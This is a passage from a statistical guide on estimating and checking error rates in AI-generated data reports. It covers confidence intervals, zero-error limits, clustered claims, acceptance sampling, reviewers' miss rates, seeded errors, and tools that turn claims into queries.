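For 5 errors in 100, the interval runs from about 2.2% to 11.2%. Most statistical software can calculate it. *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) gives a shortcut for doing it by hand, which is to add two wrong and two right claims to the sample and then use the textbook formula. For the same sample, the shortcut gives 1.9% to 11.5%.

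Agresti and Coull also compared the methods across all possible true rates. With 100 observations, the textbook interval included the true rate 92.2% of the time on average, the Wilson interval 95.1%, and the "exact" interval, which is calculated directly from the probabilities of each possible count, 96.5%. The exact interval includes the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, but it is wider than necessary, and Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative". For 5 errors in 100 it runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, so choosing it over the Wilson interval makes little difference here.

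The Wilson interval is less reliable for very accurate systems. With 100 observations and a true error rate near 0.2%, its coverage falls to about 84%, because about 16% of samples would contain at least one error and a single error puts the whole interval above the true rate. In those samples the system looks worse than it is, which is usually the safer mistake.

Current advice on testing AI models mostly supports Wilson intervals for small samples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the textbook method, but mainly has tests with thousands of questions in mind. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals included the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals or Bayesian ones, which combine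 the data with a starting assumption about which rates are likely. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which tested several methods on simulated and real evaluations, also chose Wilson for right-or-wrong data. Few teams check thousands of claims by hand, so Wilson is a sensible default.

These formulas assume that the sample is a small part of the frame. If the team checks 100 of only 200 claims and wants an estimate for just those 200, the standard error is about 30% smaller than the formulas give.

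### When checkers find no errors

A clean sample is good news, but it may be weak evidence. If a system's claim error rate is r and its errors are independent, the chance that n claims are all right is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this limit for small medical trials in which no patient has been harmed:

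upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 claims, 3/n is a good approximation. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Claims checked, all right | Exact one-sided limit | 3/n | Exact two-sided limit | Wilson upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10.0% | 11.6% | 11.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The one-sided limit is lower because it puts the whole 5% risk of being wrong on one side. It suits a team that only wants to know how bad the system could be. A team that reports two-sided intervals for other results should use the two-sided limit here too, or the clean result will look slightly better than it should.

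Surgeons have long had the same problem. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the 3/n rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a major blood vessel injury. Depending on the number of operations in a series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

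Treating the upper limit as a best guess can lead to odd comparisons, as Quigley, Revie and Dawson point out in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. Suppose the shop's old system made 5 errors in 1,000 claims, or 0.5%, and its new one made none in 100. The new system's upper limit, 3/n, is 3%, which makes it look six times worse. Quigley and colleagues suggest 2/(5n) as an estimate when there are no errors, which gives 0.4% and makes the new system look slightly better. But the data barely distinguish the two systems, because a system with a 0.5% error rate has a 61% chance of getting 100 claims right in a row.

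Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, recommend combining a clean sample with whatever else the team knows. If the last three versions of a system had error rates of around 3%, 30 clean claims should not persuade anyone that the new version is much better, because a system with a 3% error rate would produce such a sample 40% of the time. It is hard to judge how relevant the old error rates are to the new version, so it seems best to also report the limit calculated from the sample alone, which readers can use even if they disagree about the earlier evidence.

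A sample can also appear clean because checkers missed errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports no harm. If checkers miss some errors, the true limit is higher than the table shows.

### Claims in one report share mistakes

The formulas above assume that errors in different claims are independent, but errors in one report often have the same cause. In the shop's first summary, one bad join made both the regional total and the overall total wrong. A checker who has found the error in one total learns little more about the system by checking the other.

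Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size, which is the number of independent claims that would provide the same information:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of claims, m is the number from each report, and ρ measures how strongly errors within a report are correlated. The effective sample ranges from all n claims when ρ is 0, because the claims are independent, down to the number of reports when ρ is 1, because the claims in each report are then either all right or all wrong. For 300 claims in groups of ten with ρ = 0.2, the effective sample is 300/2.8, or about 107. If all 300 were right, the upper limit on the claim error rate would be about 2.8%, compared with 1.0% if the claims were independent.

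Miller's results for three AI tests give some idea of realistic values. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM includes each mathematics question in ten languages. Miller calculated the standard error for each test with and without allowing for these groups. The last two columns below come from applying the effective sample formula to Miller's ratios, and are approximate because the groups differ in size.

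| Test | Questions | Groups | Increase in standard error | Implied ρ | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times | 0.54 | 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times | 0.09 | 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times | 0.28 | 710 |

None of these tests involves reports on data, but they make a value of 0.2 look plausible. The effect can be larger. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models play games, many trials shared the same prompt, history and game. Accounting for this overlap made the intervals for individual models a median of 4.1 times wider, and the interval for the combined data 7.6 times wider.

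A team can measure the effect of clustered errors in its own sample. Suppose it checks 30 reports of ten claims each and finds 15 errors, five in each of three reports. The claim error rate is 5%, so the average report has 0.5 errors. For each report, the team subtracts 0.5 from the number of errors and squares the result. This gives 4.5² for each of the three reports with errors and 0.5² for each of the other 27, for a total of 67.5. Dividing the total by 300² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if the 300 claims were treated as independent. The sample therefore gives about as much precision as 63 independent claims.

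This calculation becomes unreliable when there are few reports. Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were too narrow in small samples, and that only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage. The problem with the simpler method is real, although the Bayesian model had an advantage because they generated the test data from it.

The best remedy is to check fewer claims per report and more reports. With ρ = 0.2, 300 claims have an effective sample size of 107 if they come from 30 reports, 214 if they come from 100 reports and 300 if each comes from a different report. However, checkers have to understand each new report and find its data. Two or three claims per report may be a good compromise, and checking at least two also lets the team estimate ρ.

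Even separate reports may not be independent. If 50 reports use the same faulty query, they share its error, so the team should treat them as one group. When the team estimates the share of reports with an error, the sample size is the number of reports, however many claims they contain. If it checks 30 reports and finds no errors, the upper limit on that share is 9.5%.

### Passing or rejecting a batch

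Sometimes a team only needs to decide whether to release a batch of insights, without estimating its error rate. Factories make the same kind of decision about batches of parts with acceptance sampling, in which inspectors check a random sample from each batch and pass the batch if they find no more than a set number of defects.

Suppose the shop wants to reject batches in which 5% or more of the claims are wrong, and the plan allows no errors in the sample. Carter and Woolson's formula also gives the number of claims to check. If 5% of the claims in a batch are wrong, the chance that a sample of n claims contains no errors is 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% when n is greater than ln(0.05)/ln(0.95), or about 58.4, so the shop needs to check 59 claims.

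With this plan, a batch with 5% errors passes about 5% of the time. But a batch with only 1% errors fails 45% of the time, because a single error in the sample is enough to reject it. The team can reject fewer good batches by checking more claims and allowing a few errors.

| Claims checked | Errors allowed | Chance that a 5% batch passes | Chance that the team rejects a 1% batch |
|---|---|---|---|
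| 59 | 0 | 5% | 45% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% | 24% |
| 124 | 2 | 5% | 13% |
| 153 | 3 | 5% | 7% |

The best plan depends on what happens after a rejection. If someone then has to check all 10,000 claims by hand, checking 153 claims first to avoid most false alarms is well worth it. If the team can easily rerun the system with a corrected query, checking 59 may be enough.

The team should correct every error it finds in the sample, even if there are few enough for the batch to pass. A passed batch may still contain many errors outside the sample. At a 1% error rate, a batch of 10,000 claims has about 100 errors in total.

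These plans also assume independent claims and a large batch. The team can make the claims independent by drawing each of the 59 from a different report. Small batches need somewhat fewer checks. For example, if ten claims in a batch of 200 are wrong, checking 51 is enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong claim.

### Comparing two systems

Telling two systems apart takes more checked claims than most people expect. Suppose their error rates are 5% and 10%, and a team checks 100 claims from each. Even if the team finds exactly 5 and 10 errors, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 12 percentage points, so the result is compatible with the systems having equal error rates.

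Miller gives a formula for planning such comparisons. When the two samples are separate and the same size, the number of independent claims needed from each system is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the comparison 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

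| Error rates | Independent claims per system |
|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | 73 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 |
| 3% and 6% | 746 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,316 |

Telling a 5% error rate from a 10% one therefore takes about 430 claims per system. If the claims come in groups of ten with ρ = 0.2, it takes 2.8 times as many, or about 1,210 claims from 121 reports per system. With 100 independent claims per system, the team would have an 80% chance of telling a system with a 5% error rate from a worse one only if the worse one's error rate were at least about 17%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, cites 2020 research which found that many standard language tests were too small to reliably detect the differences that papers claimed.

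Giving both systems the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed. Some questions are hard for every system, and comparing the answers question by question removes the effect of that shared difficulty. If the correlation between the two systems' errors is 0.3, about 310 questions are enough to tell a 5% error rate from a 10% one. This works well when each question has one answer to check. It is harder with open-ended reports, because the two systems may write about different things. The team can still give both systems the same data and compare the error rates of the two reports in each pair.

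If the team can't check that many claims, it can report how likely it is that one system is better. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation for this. Suppose the team finds 5 errors in 100 claims from one system and 10 in 100 from another. If it assumes beforehand that every error rate is equally likely, the probability that the first system is better is about 90%. That may be enough to choose between two systems that cost the same, but not to justify an expensive switch.

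### Rare, severe errors

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare errors. If 1 claim in 1,000 names the wrong medication, a team has to check 2,995 claims for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error. For medical reports, Thomson and Reiter suggest a target of fewer than 0.001 errors per report. Showing that fewer than 1 report in 1,000 contains an error would require checking about 3,000 reports and finding no errors. Even at 30 minutes per report, that would take one checker 1,500 hours.

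A better approach is to list the errors that would do serious harm and check every claim that could contain one. If 300 of a quarter's 10,000 claims name a medication, the team can check all 300 and draw a random sample from the remaining 9,700. Because the team checks all 300, they add no sampling uncertainty to that quarter's error rate, and the team can combine the two groups with the same weights as before.

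This only works if the team can find all the risky claims. Searching for a list of medications will miss a misspelt or made-up name. The random sample from the rest may turn up such names, but even if a sample of 300 contains none, they could still make up 1% of the rest.

The team should report severe errors separately from the overall claim error rate, because that rate counts a dangerous mistake the same as a rounding mistake.

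### Stopping early

Under the 59-claim plan, a team that only wants a decision can stop checking at the first error, since the batch has already failed. But if it stops there, dividing errors by claims checked will overestimate the error rate on average. For example, if the true rate is 5% and the first error is in the fourth claim, the estimate is 25%. Some samples would give lower figures, but the average over many samples is about 16%, three times the true rate.

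A checker who stops early after finding no errors in the first 20 claims can only put an upper limit of 14% on the error rate. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 claims with no errors found.

Repeating the test until a batch passes raises the chance of accepting a bad batch. A batch with 5% errors has about a 5% chance of passing one 59-claim test, but a 22% chance of passing at least one of five tests on fresh samples. A team that wants to allow a second attempt should plan for it from the start. Requiring 72 clean claims on each attempt, instead of 59, keeps the chance that a 5% batch passes at least one of the two at about 5%.

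If the team changes the system after a failed test, it can test the new version, but only on newly drawn claims. The old sample is no longer a fair test because the team may have fixed exactly the errors it contained.

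## How many errors reviewers miss

The sampling calculations assume that reviewers notice every wrong claim they check, but in experiments people often miss them. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that a reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of correct claims that the reviewer leaves unflagged. Suppose 100 of a system's 1,000 claims are wrong, and a reviewer flags 60 of them along with 9 of the 900 correct ones. Sensitivity is 60% and specificity is 99%. Someone who sees only the reviewer's list of 69 flagged claims can't tell that another 40 errors exist.

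### Detection rates in experiments

Spreadsheets provide the best evidence, because researchers have been asking people to find errors in them since the early 1990s. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews nine such experiments, in which more than 1,000 participants found an average of 60% of the errors. People working alone to inspect computer code do no better. The same paper reports that they find 20% to 40% of errors, and an earlier review, *Thinking is Bad* (2008), reports 40% to 60%.

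*The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) describes an experiment by Warren Anderson in which 65 people inspected a spreadsheet with 15 planted errors. The participants had used spreadsheets for almost seven years on average. They found 37% of the errors overall, but the detection rate differed greatly from one error to another.

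| Planted error | People who found it |
|---|---|
| A formula leaves out a variable | 58% |
| A sum includes extra cells | 57% |
| A formula adds the wrong cell | 42% |
| A typing error in the data | 32% |
| A formula sums values that it should not | 17% |
| A number stored as text | 15% |
| A year 2000 date problem | 2% |

The shop's double-counted parcels most resemble the error that 17% of people found.

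In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008), 13 professionals and 34 students were asked to correct a spreadsheet with 42 planted errors. The professionals corrected 72% of the errors and the students 58%. Of the four spelling errors, the professionals corrected only 17% and the students 11%. In an earlier experiment with a nearly identical spreadsheet, students who had been warned about spelling errors found 66% of them. A checking form should therefore name every type of error reviewers should look for.

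Experience did not always help. One formula used a limit of 7,000, although a note on the sheet gave 70,000. Only 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students, perhaps because the professionals understood the formula at a glance and did not read the number. Another formula pointed to the wrong cell. Of the professionals, 38% fixed it and another 46% noticed it but entered a wrong correction, so someone needs to check the corrections too.

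Bishop and McDaid also recorded which cells people looked at, and the share inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in the number of errors corrected. So reviewers probably miss some errors because they never really look at the claim, which is a good reason to require a written verdict on every claim.

Planted errors may differ from real ones, so Aurigemma and Panko used 97 mistakes that students had made by accident while building 44 spreadsheets. Other students inspected one spreadsheet each and found 54 of the mistakes, or 56%. They found 69% of the slips in entering a formula or number, but only 48% of the mistakes in which the builder had planned the wrong calculation. A wrong plan can produce a formula that looks normal. For the same reason, a query that adds up the wrong orders can be harder to notice than a mistyped total.

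People who review AI-written text can miss even more errors. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. Four flawed replies are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but the study shows that professional knowledge alone is a weak safeguard when the draft reads well.

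### When errors are rare

Most of the spreadsheets in these experiments contained many errors. If an AI system gets only 2% of its claims wrong, a reviewer may read 50 claims before finding an error, and become less attentive. Psychologists study this effect with visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of bags. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

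In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that nothing was there, although their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The shift was not significantly smaller for radiologists and airport security officers than for novices. The largest shifts tended to come from small studies, so the average may be too high. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of the images and attributed the misses mainly to lapses of attention.

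Checking a total differs from searching an image because a reviewer who has to recalculate each figure and write it down can't glance at the claim and move on. The rarity of errors therefore probably matters less when checking totals this way. It may matter more for wrong names and misleading wording, which reviewers often judge by reading.

Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people were told after every image whether they had been right, probably because they kept hearing that there was nothing to find. Feedback at the end of a batch had no reliable effect, but all the evidence on that came from one publication.

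### Choosing reviewers and settling disputes

A reviewer of data insights needs to know the subject and be able to query the records. A sales manager may know that Costa never places large orders but not how to find a double-counted parcel, while an analyst may write a technically correct query for the wrong definition of revenue. If nobody has both skills, two people can review together. Aurigemma and Panko cite the US Army Corps of Engineers, which had legal trouble after opponents found errors in its planning models and now requires both subject experts and software specialists to inspect new models.

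Years of experience are a poor way to choose reviewers. Panko cites a 1993 study in which experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than others but found no more errors. Bishop and McDaid found that professionals did catch more errors than students, and suspect that the older study went wrong by letting people rate their own expertise. Testing candidates avoids having to judge their skill from their experience. The basketball annotators' pass mark of 70% is reasonable given the experiments above, but someone who only just passes may miss three errors in ten. The test should include each kind of error that matters, because a candidate could otherwise reach 70% by finding only wrong numbers. Training can use another text with known errors, so that reviewers see what they missed before they start work.

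Code inspectors also find a smaller share of the errors in longer inspections, so they usually cover only about 100 statements in a session and limit preparation and meetings to about two hours each, according to Aurigemma and Panko.

More reviewers find more errors, but each one adds less than the last. Bishop and McDaid combined individual students' results into every possible group of three and counted an error as corrected if at least one member had corrected it. The groups corrected 81% of errors on average, compared with 58% for one student. If a team has to correct an important report, a second reviewer is probably worth adding. If the team only wants to estimate an error rate, the second reviewer can check just part of the same sample, which is enough to measure how much the first one missed.

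Reviewers should work alone before they discuss what they found. Bishop and McDaid cite an experiment in which groups of three inspected a spreadsheet separately and then together. The groups found 83% of the errors, and the whole gain from working as a group came from pooling the errors members had already found alone. Discussion is useful for settling disagreements, but if it starts too early, one confident person can talk the others out of a correct verdict.

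A majority vote among three people is the simplest way to settle a dispute, and Thomson and Reiter used it. It works well for choosing between two error categories, but it discards real errors that only one person noticed. It is better to check every flag against the records, even if only one reviewer raised it.

A person who resolves a disagreement between reviewers can make their verdicts agree without making them right. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, 412 students looked for errors that researchers had introduced while copying 20 data sheets. Students who typed the data a second time and compared the two versions did best. Their mistakes came from making the two versions match each other instead of the original sheets. The study suggests giving mismatches to a new person. For insights, that person should see the claim and the records before seeing the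 reviewers' verdicts.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, check the same 100 claims.

| | Ben flags | Ben does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana flags | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Ana does not flag | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of claims on which Ana and Ben give the same verdict, here 94%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most claims are correct and two people who each flagged a few at random would also agree most of the time. If Ana and Ben each flagged five of the 100 claims and had none in common, their raw agreement would still be 90%.

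Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Ana flags 12% of claims and Ben flags 10%, so by chance they would both flag 1.2% (0.12 × 0.10) and both pass 79.2% (0.88 × 0.90), for a chance agreement of 80.4%. They actually agree on 94%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.804)/(1 − 0.804), or 0.69, which means they achieved about 69% of the possible agreement beyond chance. If they share no flags, kappa is slightly below zero.

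Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

For Ana and Ben it is about 0.70, almost the same as kappa. But it also works with more than two reviewers, claims that some reviewers skipped, and scales on which some disagreements are larger than others, such as counts of errors per report.

None of these figures measures accuracy. Kappa is 0.69 whether the 86 claims that neither reviewer flagged are all correct or 20 of them are wrong. Reviewers who use the same faulty method can agree perfectly and still be wrong. If Ana and Ben both check the shop's total by adding up the table that joins orders to parcels, both get 2,800 and approve it. High agreement shows that the rules are clear enough for two people to apply the same way, but the rules or the method may still be wrong.

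Thomson and Reiter's table of annotator disagreements shows more directly what people miss. At least two of the three annotators agreed on the category of 397 errors. For 103 of these (26%), the third annotator had marked no error, which Thomson and Reiter attribute mostly to oversight. The third annotator left unmarked about a fifth of the wrong names and wrong numbers, a third of the wrong words, and nearly half of the phrases that were misleading in context (9 of 19).

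This count leaves out any error that two or all three annotators missed, because an error needed at least two marks to get a majority category. If every annotator had missed errors independently and at the same rate, that rate would be about 10%, and there would be about 12 such errors. The real number was probably higher, because annotators missed some kinds of error more often than others, and two people are more likely to miss the same error if it is one of those kinds.

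### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to plant known errors, called seeded errors, and count how many the reviewers find. Aurigemma and Panko trace the method to Mills, who proposed it for computer programs in 1972. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 seeded errors, the estimated sensitivity is 70%. The method also gives an estimate of the number of real errors. If the same reviewer finds 7 real errors, and finds real errors at the same 70% rate, the estimated total is 10.

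To seed errors, someone other than the reviewers changes a few correct claims, keeps a list of the changes and reverses them before anyone uses the report. For the shop, this person might credit an order to the wrong customer, replace a total with the double-counted one or divide by the wrong number of orders. The mix should resemble the errors the system makes.

That is hard to achieve. People tend to plant errors that are simple to describe, and Aurigemma and Panko cite software research in which seeding correctly predicted how many easy errors remained but not how many difficult ones did. Seeded errors can also stand out from the surrounding text. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a test in which a model inserted contradictions into scientific papers. Raters found that 34% of the 50 they examined did not fit with the neighbouring sentences. Changing only one name or number in a sentence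 reduces this problem.

The evidence is mixed on how much it matters whether errors are seeded or natural. The students who inspected natural mistakes found 56% of them, which is close to the usual result with seeded errors. However, eleven programs that look for spreadsheet errors found an average of 27% of Anderson's seeded errors, while two such programs usefully flagged the students' natural mistakes in only 5 of 970 opportunities. The tests were not identical, but they suggest that seeded errors may be particularly misleading as a test of automatic checkers.

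Seeding also changes how people search. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues' *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), people looked for rare letters among similar ones. When the researchers mixed in extra images with known targets and gave feedback on those, people found more of the real targets, 76% instead of 68% in one experiment. But in another experiment, people got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the extra images. Seeding wrong totals may therefore help reviewers find wrong totals but not invented customers. It may also make their sensitivity look higher than it is without seeding.

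A team can reduce this effect by keeping seeded errors rare. If one claim in 20 contains a seeded error, measuring sensitivity with 20 seeded errors takes 400 claims, so the test is best spread over several weeks. Airports similarly project images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, which lets them track each screener over time. If the main aim is to catch more errors, a second reviewer may help as much. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen the images.

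### Comparing two reviewers' lists

Comparing the errors that two reviewers find gives another estimate of how many they missed, without planting any errors. Suppose Ana flags 12 errors and Ben flags 10, and a check against the records confirms that all of them are real. Eight are the same, so together they found 14. Ben found 8 of Ana's 12, or two thirds. If he found the same share of all errors, then his 10 are two thirds of the total, so there are 15 errors and one remains unfound.

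estimated total = (Ana's errors × Ben's errors) / errors both found = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Biologists use this formula, called the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, to count animals. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, they catch and tag some animals, release them, and see how many in a later catch have tags. Few tags suggest a large population. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out that the calculation needs only how many errors each inspector alone found and how many both found, so a team can add up the counts from many reports.

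The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) mentions Chapman's correction for small counts, which adds one to each number before calculating and subtracts one at the end, giving 14.9 here. A rough 95% interval extends to about 17, so Ana and Ben may have missed anywhere from zero to three errors. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four inspectors, which is more than most teams will have.

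The larger problem is the assumption that Ben is as likely to find the errors Ana missed as the ones she found. Some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose ten more errors come from a faulty join that neither reviewer would notice. The true total is then 25, but the counts are still 12, 10 and 8, and the estimate is still 15. Students in Bishop and McDaid's experiment also tended to miss the same errors. If each found 58% of the errors independently, three of them together would miss 0.42³, or 7%, but they missed 19%. Part of the gap comes from spelling errors that most of them ignored, but the rest suggests that many of them missed errors in the same formulas. The estimate is also too low when reviewers talk to each other or use the same query.

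The estimate can also be too high. If Ana concentrates on names and Ben on totals, they may share only two errors, and the formula gives 60. Careless matching also raises the estimate. Ana may write that the South's sales are wrong while Ben writes that the query counted order 6 twice, and someone may treat this one error as two. Two such mistakes would reduce the overlap from eight to six and raise the estimate from 15 to 20. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) compares this to studies of animals' genetic samples, in which a laboratory error creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again. Numbering every claim before the review starts prevents most of these mistakes.

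More advanced methods set a limit on how strongly two lists can depend on each other and give a range of totals, but someone has to choose the limit. For insights, a simpler remedy is to pick a few reports and have a skilled analyst recalculate every claim from the records, without time pressure or access to the reviewers' queries. This will reveal any errors in those reports that both reviewers missed, unless the analyst misses them too.

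### Correcting the error rate

Once a team knows its reviewers' sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the error rate they report. The claims they flag are a mixture of real errors and false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes this as an equation, which in this setting is:

flagged rate = sensitivity × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate)

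Solving it for the error rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

error rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If reviewers flag 6% of claims, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.99, the estimated true error rate is (0.06 − 0.01)/(0.70 − 0.01), or about 7.2%. In 1,000 claims, there would be about 72 errors. Reviewers would flag 60 claims, of which about 51 would be errors and 9 would be correct.

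The corrected error rate is only as accurate as the two rates used to calculate it. Suppose a reviewer found 14 of 20 seeded errors. The 95% Wilson interval for the reviewer's sensitivity is 48% to 85%. The corrected error rate would be about 11% at 48% sensitivity and about 6% at 85%. If the reviewer had found 140 of 200 seeded errors, the interval for sensitivity would be 63% to 76%, and the corrected rate would be between 6.7% and 8.0%.

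The 6% is uncertain too. If it comes from 30 flags in 500 claims, the interval for the corrected rate is 4.7% to 10.8% even when the sensitivity is known exactly. Estimating the sensitivity from only 20 seeded errors widens the interval to roughly 4.5% to 12.5%. Almost all the extra width is at the top, because the true error rate could be much higher if the reviewer misses more errors than expected.

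In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer found a difference of 11 percentage points between two versions of a test. After correction, the difference was 3 points, with an interval from −15 to 20, so it was no longer clear which version had the higher rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for such intervals and a way to divide checking between right and wrong examples that makes the intervals as short as possible.

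A small error in specificity can change the estimated error rate substantially. With the same 6% of claims flagged, the estimate is 8.6% if specificity is 1 and 4.5% if it is 0.97. If reviewers flag fewer claims than the expected number of false alarms, the formula gives a meaningless negative error rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes. If sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero and the estimate becomes unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns.

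Reviewers can avoid most of this by checking every flag again and removing the false alarms, after which specificity hardly matters. If 25 of the 30 flags are real errors, the confirmed rate is 5%, and dividing it by 0.70 gives 7.1%.

The correction also assumes that reviewers judge the new claims as accurately as they judged those in the test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applied the formula to comparisons of peer reviews, calls this "a plausible but untested assumption" for one group of its data. It is less plausible if the seeded errors were wrong names and the reports mostly contain totals. If there are enough seeded errors, a team should estimate sensitivity separately for each type of claim and correct each rate before combining them.

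Missed errors also weaken a pass-or-fail test. Under the shop's plan, a batch passes if reviewers find no errors in 59 claims. If reviewers catch every error, a batch with errors in 5% of its claims should pass only about 5% of the time. If they catch only 70% of errors, they would notice errors in 3.5% of claims, and the batch would pass 12% of the time. The shop would have to check 85 claims to bring that back to 5%.

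## Using query tools, source links and AI judges

Software can help a reviewer check a claim by writing a query, linking a number to the record it came from, or judging the claim itself. Most of these tools save time, but people disagree with them often enough that a team needs to know which errors the tools miss.

### Turning a sentence into queries

*Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (Jo, Trummer and colleagues, 2018) presents AggChecker, which works like a spell checker for numbers. A user supplies a text and a database, and the program colours the numbers that seem not to match the data.

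The program first lists the pieces that a query could contain: functions such as count and sum, columns of numbers, and filters such as "region is South". It gives each piece keywords, including synonyms. It then collects keywords for each claim from its sentence, nearby sentences and headlines, and gives more weight to words close to the number. It matches the two sets of keywords to find which pieces probably belong in the query.

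For example, a newspaper article on lifetime bans in American football states that "one was for gambling". A query that counts all gambling suspensions in the data returns 5, while one that counts only the indefinite suspensions returns 1. The first query looks more likely from the wording alone, because the article doesn't use "indef", the data's term for these bans. AggChecker ranks the second query higher because its result matches the text and because 11 of the article's 13 claims need a filter on the length of the suspension.

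AggChecker runs tens of thousands of candidate queries for a typical article. If the most likely query returns a number that rounds to the one in the text, the program treats the claim as correct. The reviewer can hover over a claim to read a description of that query, pick another from a list, or build one from the suggested pieces.

Using the printed number as a clue to the right query makes sense when most claims are right, but it can hide an error. The shop's summary gives 2,000 for the South, which is actually the total for the whole shop. A program that favours queries whose results match the printed number might choose one without the region filter and approve the claim. Reviewers therefore need to read the description of the query even when the colour marks the claim as correct.

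Jo and colleagues tested AggChecker on 53 articles with 392 claims, taken from newspapers, Wikipedia and summaries of surveys. Without human help, it flagged 70.8% of the wrong claims, but only 36.2% of the claims it flagged were wrong.

Eight people, seven of them computer science majors, also checked six of the articles. They had 5 minutes for a short article and 20 for a long one, and alternated between AggChecker and plain SQL. On average they verified claims six times as fast with AggChecker, and 83% of the time they used one of its first five suggested queries.

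Participants found 100% of the wrong claims with AggChecker, compared with 30% using SQL. These percentages are very weak evidence, because the six articles contained only three wrong claims. Several people checked each article, but their checks covered the same three errors. If we treat those errors as a sample, finding all three gives a 95% Wilson interval of 44% to 100%. The time limits also affect the comparison, because anyone who ran out of time before reaching a wrong claim would have missed it. The speed result has better support because it comes from more than 50 claims.

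### From keywords to language models

In *Scrutinizer*, Karagiannis, Saeed and colleagues (2020) adapted the idea for the International Energy Agency, whose annual report runs to more than 600 pages. Three experts had checked each of 1,539 statistical claims in the 2018 edition, which took months. Many claims needed formulas, such as growth rates, that AggChecker could not build.

Scrutinizer learns from earlier checks to predict the table, row, column and formula needed to check a claim. Experts confirm or correct the predictions, and Scrutinizer then builds the query and adds their answers to its training data. It can also suggest a correction. For a false claim that electricity demand grew by 2.5%, it finds no query that returns 2.5%, but it can suggest 3% because a query on the same subject returns that figure.

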